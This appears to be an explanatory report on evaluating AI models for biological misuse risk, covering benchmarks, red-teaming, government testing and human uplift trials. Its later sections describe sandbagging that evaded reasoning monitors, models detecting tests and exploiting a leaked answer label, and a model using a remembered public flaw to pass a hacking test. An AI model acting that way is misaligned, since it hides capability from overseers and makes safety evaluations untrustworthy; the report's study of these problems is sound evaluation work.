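The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to laboratory work. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, built it from problems that virologists had faced in their own labs. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions, of which 322 remained after review, editing and trials on non-experts. Most include an image. Each question describes an experiment and lists four to ten statements about it, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones.

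Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. The low average mostly reflects the scoring, which gives credit for a question only if the test-taker judges every statement in it correctly. Someone who judges each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get all six right about 23% of the time, if the judgments are independent. At 91% per statement, the figure would be about 57%. A modest advantage on each statement can therefore produce a much larger lead on the test.

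Models have improved steadily on the VCT. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 reached 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own fields, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April 2026 and beat all of them. In September OpenAI measured Astra at 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and got 57.8%.

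LAB-Bench covers a wider range of research tasks, such as reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences and correcting laboratory protocols. Its public version has 1,967 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, with a baseline from PhD-level biologists. OpenAI removed the answer choices from the 108 protocol questions, so the model has to explain in its own words what went wrong with an experiment. The 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists was 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes.

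A claim that a model has reached "expert level" in biology means little without the name of the test, because the same model beats expert virologists at troubleshooting on one test and falls well short of experienced biologists on another. Differences in the format and in the groups of experts may explain some of this gap. When testers converted five kinds of LAB-Bench sequence question from multiple choice to free response in 2024, o1 and most of the other models did worse, presumably because they could no longer rule out implausible options.

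### Tasks done with software

A model that can run programs and search databases can do some research by itself. Anthropic's BioMysteryBench has 99 questions about real, messy biological data, such as which organ a sample came from. The model chooses its own methods and is graded only on its final answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, at least one of up to five experts solved 76 of the questions, and no expert solved the other 23. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which tried each question five times, scored 82.6% on the solvable questions and about 30% on the unsolved ones. On the solvable questions, it nearly always got either all five attempts right or none. On the unsolved ones, it usually succeeded only once or twice, so those successes were partly luck.

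The benchmark measures skill at useful science rather than misuse. SecureBio's tasks, which are closer to misuse, include programming a laboratory robot, carrying out parts of a protein design project with biological AI tools, and getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In another test, a model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. A helpful-only version of Astra later reached 83% across six tasks, 14 points more than Sol's 69% on the same tasks. The 82% must have come from a different set of tasks or a different version of Sol, so comparing it with Astra's 83% would understate the gain.

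| Test | What it measures | Size | Human result | Recent model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Background knowledge | More than 1,200 questions | 60% (WMDP as a whole) | About 87% (o1, WMDP as a whole) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory troubleshooting | 322 questions | 22% average | 56–58% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions, open-ended | Correcting published procedures | 108 questions | 54% (80th percentile) | 41–45% (GPT-6 Astra) |
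| BioMysteryBench | Data analysis with software | 99 questions | At least one expert solved 76 | 83% of those 76, 30% of the rest (Claude Mythos Preview) |

### Experts who question the model

In red-teaming, a specialist holds an open-ended conversation with the model and follows up on whatever looks promising or worrying. Three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience did this with GPT-5.5. They found that it would discuss dangerous subjects conceptually but usually left out practical details. They thought this would limit its value to a novice, but that an experienced person could still use it to find the main obstacles in a project and choose among design tools. When asked what experiments should follow from a set of samples, the model proposed a series much like one that scientists had already carried out but not published.

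No multiple-choice test would have found that. With Sol, SecureBio's experts went further and reported "meaningful expert uplift" on dual-use tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful uses, although the model still needed human judgment. Their opinion is valuable but hard to check, because three other scientists might have asked different questions and been less impressed, and nobody attempted the same tasks without the model.

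Red-teamers also look for weaknesses in safeguards, and OpenAI has done this jointly with government testers. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how the company had biologists test its safeguards in realistic situations and worked with CAISI, its British counterpart and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Testers can also measure safeguards with a fixed set of prompts. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that Sol refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts and correctly answered 99% of harmless ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. Testers need both measurements because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless to biologists.

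### What federal testers have published

The U.S. and British institutes published two joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, and both covered biology. The first was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second was of o1, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the models for comparison.

The American institute tested o1 on five of the eight LAB-Bench categories. The model did about as well as human experts at reading tables and worse in the other four categories. With software, it came close to the experts on DNA and protein sequences. The British institute also tested o1's biological abilities but did not publish the results.

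Some of the American results are imprecise because the tests were small. The institutes estimated the standard error, a measure of chance variation, by dividing the spread of the results by the square root of one less than the number of questions. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is about two percentage points on the 600 sequence questions but nine on the 33 cloning questions. The marking was also strict. On the free-response questions, o1 lost credit for answering 380 instead of 379, an error that might ruin some experiments but not affect others.

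Since then, the center has mostly published evaluations of Chinese models, and these have included little biology. NIST presented the 2025 evaluation of several DeepSeek models as a response to the AI Action Plan, which called for research on Chinese frontier models. Its main finding on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was that, as of November 2025, it was the most capable Chinese model yet. NIST gives results on cyberattacks for Kimi K3, which the center tested with the British institute in 2026.

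CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. The evaluation covered biology only as part of general science. The model scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while GPT-5.5 scored 96% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The gap in science was much smaller than the overall lag suggests, and CAISI found larger gaps in hacking and software engineering. However, science exam questions are a poor guide to misuse, and the evaluation included no test for misuse.

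The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers biological misuse. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive questions than American models did, which reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability. CAISI also pointed out that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. An open-weight model's knowledge is therefore more important than its refusals.

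Of these seven evaluations, only those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and GLM-5.2 clearly examined biological misuse or the skills behind it. Federal testers have done more than they have published. OpenAI says that CAISI had evaluated its models' chemical and biological abilities for more than a year, and the center continued testing after the White House halted publication. But o1, now two years old, is the most recent American model to have its own biology report in NIST's list of publications. Current published figures on American models come from the developers and from outside groups such as SecureBio.

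### Testing biological design tools

Chatbot tests don't work for most biological design tools. These tools take in a protein or DNA sequence and produce another sequence or a prediction, so they can't answer a question about a failed experiment. Many can't be tested for refusals because they don't hold conversations. Evaluators also can't identify the risky tools by size. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model, adjusted with good biological data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria.

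Testers usually hide some laboratory results from such a tool and measure how well it predicts them. OpenAI gives its general-purpose models a test of this kind, which the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed using a harmless virus that carries genes in medical treatments. The model sees 5,000 variants of the virus's shell, with measurements of how well each one assembles, and then ranks 1,100 more. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and about 0 if the two are unrelated. A simple method using ESM-2, a published protein model, scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, and OpenAI had set its level of concern at 0.600. Testers could give a specialized tool much the same task and compare its score directly with these.

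Prediction is easier to test than design because predictions can be checked against existing measurements, and a new design has none. One shortcut is to have a second AI model judge the designs. OpenAI used to do this with DNA sequences but retired the test because a high score might only mean that the model had learned to imitate the judge's mistakes. Making the material and seeing whether it works is more reliable. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute did this with genomes composed by AI, and 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Doing the same with viruses that infect people would be irresponsible, so even the best test of a design tool relies on a harmless substitute.

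Testers also have to consider how users might modify a published model. Some developers leave data on dangerous viruses out of the training set, and a test of the original model may show that this worked. But a user could then retrain the model on the missing data, and CSIS reports that this has already happened with one model. A thorough evaluation would therefore also test a retrained version.

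All seven federal evaluations concern general-purpose models. CAISI's chemistry and biology team studies how well AI can design molecules, but design tools are still the largest gap in the published record. Britain may fill some of that gap. It has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money, and Google DeepMind may give the lab access to its specialized science models.

### From a score to a danger

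People who run these tests often say that a low score can rule out a danger but a high score cannot establish one. This reasoning is sound if the test is easier than the dangerous task, since a model that fails the test would then also fail the task. Passing proves much less. For example, Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist, who had trained in virology, would presumably have done well on a virology exam, but he never produced a working weapon.

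In discussing their results on o1, the institutes wrote that multiple-choice tests are most informative when they reveal large gaps between a model and trained experts. Once a model reaches the experts' level, testers need other methods, such as watching people attempt laboratory work with its help. The American institute said it was still uncertain what o1's abilities meant for real-world risk.

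There is good reason to be cautious about high scores. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*, GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond but only 60% to 75%, depending on the field, on questions drawn from actual research projects. Within chemistry, it scored 85% on one kind of task and 23% on another. SecureBio found a similar gap in a task much closer to misuse. The helpful-only version of Sol set a record for getting past the checks on DNA orders, but its method would have been inconvenient for a real attacker, so the score overstated the practical danger.

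Low scores deserve more suspicion than they usually get. OpenAI concluded that Astra could not give an expert dangerous new abilities after the model fell short on all four of OpenAI's current design tests. In one, the model had to predict how small changes would affect a well-studied human protein. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI reasons that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that struggles with it is unlikely to manage the harder job. That seems plausible, but someone with a laboratory wouldn't need accurate predictions, because they could have the model suggest many candidates and test them to find the best one. The threshold is also uncertain, since it came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and OpenAI calls it preliminary.

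A model working alone may also fail because of mistakes that a human partner would easily fix. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 reason well about biology and then lose marks for indenting a computer program wrongly, which any competent programmer could have corrected quickly. A low score is therefore better evidence about a model acting alone than about a capable person using it. Still, if a model scored far below experts on several different tests, with its safeguards off and good tools available, it would be hard to believe that the model could guide a novice through the work.

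### Old tests and leaked answers

A benchmark is saturated when strong models' scores cluster near the highest score it can reliably measure. This can happen well below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. OpenAI thinks two of its four troubleshooting tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On one of them, which uses procedures that scientists wrote from their own laboratory work, Astra scored only 48%, or 63% with refusals counted as successes.

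Evaluators respond by writing harder tests. SecureBio now has a 96-question test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, and a second version of the VCT. But scores on a new test can't be compared with the previous year's, because the test didn't exist then. New models also don't always do better on the harder tests. Astra scored 61.6% on the specialists' test, below Sol's 67.6%.

A good score may also reflect memory instead of skill if the questions or answers were in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. In the clearest recent case, a hacking test required Astra to exploit a particular software flaw. Astra failed, then recalled a different flaw that was already public and used that one to succeed. OpenAI warned that past exposure may have inflated the results. DeepSeek V4 may be a milder case. On the tests its developer reported, it matched American models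 that were two months old. On CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, it matched one that was eight months old. The developer may instead have chosen tests that favored its model, but keeping some questions private protects against both problems.

Biology evaluators have adopted the same remedy. OpenAI's newest design tests use unpublished laboratory results. CAISSI and Scale AI also withheld the questions of their first joint benchmark, on chemistry, so that models could not have seen them before, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The drawback is that outside scientists can't check the withheld questions for mistakes.

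### Models that hold back or notice the test

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, the company's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, did not detect it. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag undetected when instructed to, but not that it did so in its biology tests, where it received no such instruction.

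OpenAI has responded by continuing to monitor the model's reasoning while developing audits that don't depend on it. Comparing versions of a model also helps a little. On the new design tests, the helpful-only version of Astra did about as well as the ordinary one, so a trained reluctance to help with biology probably isn't hiding much ability there. The comparison would not reveal whether both versions were deliberately holding back. Such sandbagging is the most serious threat to the claim that low scores are reassuring, because it could make the most dangerous model look weak.

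Models can also detect that they are being tested. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that across 2,544 attempts at biology tasks, Kimi K3 repeatedly reasoned about a "grader" and what answer it wanted, even when there was no grader. In a protein test at OpenAI, the model had to find which of five candidates would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some unfinished versions of OpenAI's models inferred from a label in the test software that the number was always one. With that information, random guessing would be right 20% of the time, while Sol had scored 7.6% and Astra zero. Staff found the leak by reading records of the models' work, and it contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

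This awareness distorts tests of ability less than it distorts tests of safeguards. A model that tries hard because it expects to be graded shows its best performance, which is what evaluators want to measure, provided it doesn't cheat. But a model that refuses dangerous requests only when it suspects a test would look much safer than it is. One way to address this is to make tests resemble ordinary use, as OpenAI does by building some of its general safety tests to look like difficult conversations with real users. This is harder for biological weapons, because few users ask for help with them and those who do have strong reasons to disguise their requests.

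## What have trials with human participants found?

AI models help beginners a great deal with biology problems they solve at a computer. Nobody has shown that the models help beginners finish difficult laboratory work much more often, but the evidence is limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. Only nine of its 153 participants completed the main series of tasks, which is too few to tell whether the AI models of mid-2025 made a difference.

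### How a trial works

In a human uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model and compare the results. The method comes largely from medicine, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) draws on medical standards for planning and reporting trials.

Most researchers choose to test novices. Hong and colleagues accepted nobody with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led trial whose organizers wanted people who could follow technical advice. Volunteers for its biology part had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a biology degree.

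The treatment group usually gets AI models and the internet, and the control group gets the internet alone. Keeping the control group from using AI takes some work because search engines now display AI-written summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked these summaries and all known chatbots on participants' devices and on the network. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that people in the control group can open a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere.

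Without random assignment, people who like computers might choose the AI group, and their skill would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, including differences the researchers haven't thought of. In Hong's trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using random numbers that NIST publishes, so others could check the assignment afterward.

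Researchers also choose a main outcome, called the primary endpoint, and ideally register it before they begin. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever looked best. By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result at least as large less than 5% of the time. If a model has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated measures, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant.

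Researchers can grade some laboratory work with instruments, for example by counting living cells, but written plans need human judges, who might be more generous if they knew a model had helped. In the Amazon-led trial, staff removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before experts saw the plans. Hong and colleagues gave participants nicknames like "Wise Wolf" and mixed the two groups' samples before assessing them. Participants always know which group they are in, because no placebo can stand in for a chatbot, and their expectations of AI may affect how hard they try.

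The number of participants limits what a trial can detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos, a federal weapons laboratory, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a human protein, a common procedure that takes about three days. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 succeeded on the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, 66 of the 252 ways to divide the ten into two groups of five, or 26%, would still put at least three of those four in the AI group. The result is therefore consistent with either a large benefit or no benefit.

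The second attempts add little evidence because experts gave hints to people who were stuck and the control group's figures are inconsistent. The paper reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, but a total of three.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance. They observed, for example, that an earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations are useful, but they don't measure how much a model raises the chance of success.

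### Written attack plans

RAND and OpenAI each published an early trial in January 2024, and Gupta and colleagues summarize both. RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some also with an AI model from the summer of 2023. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students, with and without GPT-4, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old.

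Anthropic reported larger gains in 2025. In its trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Each group had only eight to ten people, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for these ratios, so some of the gain may be due to chance. Their table also includes two other Anthropic studies, a 2024 trial of Claude 3 with 30 experts and a laboratory exercise with eight people. Neither found evidence of uplift, but both were also small.

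The Amazon-led trial was much larger, with 527 participants working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, 139 of them on biology. Each received the profile of a fictional attacker with a limited budget and had six hours to write a plan. One group had only the internet, and another also had an unreleased AI model. A third group wrote a plan with the internet alone, then came back for four hours to revise it with the model. This design separates the model's help with writing a plan from its help with improving one. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

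The researchers had decided in advance that uplift would count as "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both new and revised plans. By that standard, the model gave material uplift in the radiological part but not in biology. Technical experts estimated that model-assisted plans had an average 23% chance of successfully delivering the weapon in the radiological part, compared with 7% in biology.

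"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds. The threshold for material uplift was a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points for the chance of delivery, which was rated from 0 to 100%. Technical experts gave the model-assisted biology plans an average of only 7%, so the model couldn't have met the threshold on that measure even if every plan written without it had scored zero. A small chance of success could have doubled without counting as material. The model could still have met the threshold on other measures, such as the accuracy or completeness of individual steps, but it didn't. The experts were also only estimating whether the plans would work, since nobody could ethically carry them out.

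### Biology problems at a computer

The clearest evidence of uplift comes from problems with definite answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The sets included programming tasks and the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of laboratory troubleshooting questions. People in the AI group could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

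Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate," but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of correct to incorrect answers. On the virology test, the control group scored 5.1% and the AI group 27.7%. AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores, including the virology test.

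Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, assisted novices did better, scoring 28% while the best model alone scored 21%.

Some features of the trial probably exaggerate the gain. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the six sets of written questions. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, not a random one. Comparing each person's results with and without AI does remove differences in ability, but the sample is still small. Most participants were also paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to keep working on a hard question without help. If participants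 give up early when working without AI, the model looks more useful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can greatly affect performance.

Zhang and colleagues also say that safeguards barely hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. AI systems judged this from what participants wrote, and someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might not have mentioned it. The figure is a reason to test the safeguards directly, but it doesn't measure how often they worked.

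### The largest laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. For safety, the materials did not combine into anything dangerous.

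Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The 77 people in the AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The 76 in the control group could use the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

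The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) completed all three.

The AI group did somewhat better on most other measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, they found that 21 of the steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the control group. The models seem to have helped people get started and get further, though few in either group finished.

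The gap in success at growing cells was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% against 62.5%. That comparison is less trustworthy than the one that included everyone and counted the other 25 people as failures, because access to a model might affect who drops out. Excluding dropouts can therefore undo the balance that random assignment created.

### What nine successes can show

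The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's. The uncertainty in such a difference depends on the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the sizes of the groups, *n*₁ and *n*₂:

standard error = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

With 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 succeeding, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, is −8.8 to +6.1 points. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable than this formula when successes are rare, gives −9.9 to +6.9 points.

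If 1,000 novices attempted the tasks, access to the models might mean 99 fewer successes, no change, or 69 more. An increase of 69 would about double the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.5%. Hong and colleagues report a ratio of 0.79 between the two success rates, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. They did not find uplift on the primary endpoint, but they did not rule out a substantial amount either.

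The researchers had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose the size of the trial accordingly. The subject experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, also much too high. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

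Choosing a task of the right difficulty is hard. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because a model can't make much difference to a task most people can do without help. But in Hong's trial almost nobody in either group could finish, so the trial also gave little information about how much the model helped.

### The estimate of 1.4 times

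Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later analyzed all five tasks together. This analysis was post hoc, meaning they chose it after the data were in. They used a Bayesian model that treats the tasks as different but related and allows for differences in participants' skill. Results from a task with many successes, such as growing cells, can then inform the estimate for a task with very few.

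The model's best single estimate is that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value given the data and the model's assumptions, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) Access could therefore moderately reduce the chance of success, and it is unlikely to multiply that chance by much more than two and a half. The probability that access provides any benefit is 85.5%.

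The model's estimate of the ratio for the whole sequence of three core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would give almost 3, but that calculation ignores the relation between success on one task and success on another. It is also hard to generalize from the five tasks to a "typical" one, because the researchers did not pick them at random from all laboratory work, and participants could try to produce the virus only after succeeding with the cells. The estimate is a better guide than the nine successes alone, but it needs confirmation from a trial that adopts this analysis in advance.

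| Trial | Participants | Work | AI models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plans | Models of summer 2023 | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts, 50 students | Written biological tasks | GPT-4 | At most mild uplift, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8–10 per group | Plans for acquiring weapons | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2.53 and 1.70 times the control group |
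| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory | o1 | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 on first attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | Several, mid-2025 | Accuracy up from about 5% to 17% |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | Several, mid-2025 | 5.2% against 6.6% completed core tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 139 on biology | Attack plans | Unnamed, unreleased | No material uplift in biology |

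### Why the gains are larger at a computer

Participants in Zhang's computer-based trial gained far more from AI than those in Hong's laboratory trial, and the obvious differences between the models don't explain the gap. Both trials used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues had switched the safety filters off, so refusals should have hindered their participants less than Zhang's.

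It is possible but unlikely that chance explains the gap between the two trials. From a baseline of 5% accuracy, the confidence interval in Zhang's trial corresponds to a gain of 2.4 to 5.3 times. Hong's interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, so the two barely overlap. Some of the gap comes from comparing success rates as ratios. More than half of the control group succeeded in growing cells, so even if every participant with a model had succeeded, the rate would have been at most 1.8 times as high. Odds ratios don't have this ceiling, but the odds ratio for growing cells was still only 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the computer-based problems.

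Participants' difficulties came only partly from a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that textbooks leave out. Participants in both of Hong's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how somebody handles the equipment. But the results for individual tasks fit this explanation poorly. Growing cells takes sterile technique and a practiced eye, which people normally learn from a mentor. Yet the control group did much better at it than the researchers expected, and it was the task on which AI showed the clearest benefit. Much of the difficulty in assembling DNA was choosing the right fragments and reagents, and the models often gave wrong answers. These errors are the part of the problem most likely to disappear as models improve.

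Copying explains some of the difference, since participants in a written test can submit the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and that answers from the AI group often seemed to contain text the models had written. To that extent, the trial measured the models' knowledge again. When the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper needed for one set of tasks, the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. This suggests that much of the benefit on other sets came from help with finding information. However, this comparison is less reliable because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set and some models refused to answer.

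Participants may also have used the models badly. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although appearance matters in the work they were doing. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed in growing cells, but this is only weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, because people can use a model heavily without using it well. Some of Zhang's participants had experience evaluating AI models, which may have helped them, but the models alone still often outscored them.

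Models have helped novices most with questions that somebody else had already formulated, and less clearly with long projects, whether on paper or in a laboratory. The biology plans in the Amazon-led trial were written work, yet the model gave no material uplift there, so the contrast between written and laboratory work is too simple. Hong and colleagues suggest that models help more with test questions because an expert has written them in the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to notice what has gone wrong, know what to ask and recognize a bad answer. This seems the best explanation of the overall pattern. If it is right, people with some training should gain more than complete beginners, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also suggests.

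### Results that go out of date

A trial takes months to plan, run and publish, and models change in the meantime. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. By the end of 2026, their data were 16 months old, and the strongest models scored well above o3 on virology questions.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running human uplift studies in biology and other fields. They rated each difficulty by how specific it was to AI, and gave the highest rating only to the problem of a model that changes during the study. Hong's AI group gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang's trial. Letting participants use new models is realistic, but the result then reflects a mixture of models.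 Some interviewees proposed keeping one fixed version throughout, which makes a trial easier to interpret and repeat but means the model will be older when the results appear.

Trials of older models provide limited evidence about newer ones. If a weak model gave large uplift, a stronger one with similar safeguards probably would too. A finding of little or no uplift is less informative about newer models, because they may not have the older model's limitations. The uplift from a given model could also grow as people become more familiar with AI.

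It is hard to choose the right level of AI skill for trial participants. Four hours of training gave Hong's participants a common starting point, but a determined attacker could practice for months. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst case. Estimating what the most capable malicious users could do would require better-trained participants, while a trial of what ordinary people would get from a chatbot should perhaps not train them at all.

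A weak control group can make the measured uplift too small or too large. Uplift is understated if people in the control group secretly use AI. Four of the 76 in Hong's trial admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Uplift is overstated if the control group lacks tools that people really have, which by 2026 included the previous year's chatbots. To separate what one new model adds from the effect of AI as a whole, researchers would need a third group with an older model, and therefore more participants.

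Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with researchers, and three were unlikely ever to be made public because of security or commercial secrecy. Only one of the people they interviewed worked for an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that matter for release decisions. The published record could therefore differ from what developers know, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

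### What no published trial has tested

No published trial has measured how much AI models released in 2026 help novices with work in a biology laboratory, or tested AI agents that plan an experiment, run design software and send instructions to laboratory robots. Such agents might help novices more than chatbots do, because the person would have less to get right. The "new kind" of uplift study that the newsletter *Five Things* (2026) welcomed in May was a case study of one AI engineer using a coding agent, with no control group.

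Evidence is also lacking on people with some training. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and the Amazon-led trial excluded anyone with a relevant degree, on the grounds that such people can already do harm without AI. But with a model's help, a biology graduate who fails at one step could be more dangerous than a beginner who fails at all of them.

Participants in the laboratory trials were also given a laboratory, so they did not have to find premises, buy equipment or get past suppliers' checks. Hong's participants did the tasks separately rather than carrying one project from beginning to end. They worked alone for eight weeks and could not study at home, whereas a real group could divide the work among several people and continue for years. Researchers could relax most of these limits with harmless materials and enough money.

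## How are chemical, nuclear and infrastructure risks tested?

Federal weapons scientists test AI models for nuclear risks in secret and publish almost nothing about what the models can do. Developers usually test for chemical risks along with biological ones and report a single judgment on both. Most tests of infrastructure risks are hacking tests, and few of these include the systems that run physical equipment. The public therefore knows much less about all three risks than about biological ones.

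### Secret knowledge and scarce materials

A company can test a model's knowledge of biology by hiring biologists to write questions from published science and their own laboratory work, but it can't do the same for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, unless the government releases it. An AI company that wrote a correct answer key to questions on weapon design might therefore create classified data that its own employees could not lawfully keep. No comparable rule covers chemistry, so companies can write questions about chemical weapons and hire chemists to mark the answers, though they have good reason to keep the questions private.

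In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, held workshops for AI and nuclear experts with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) concludes that a nuclear attacker's main obstacle is access to high-quality nuclear material rather than knowledge. Several independent layers of guards, barriers and alarms protect this material, so even perfect design advice would help most groups very little.

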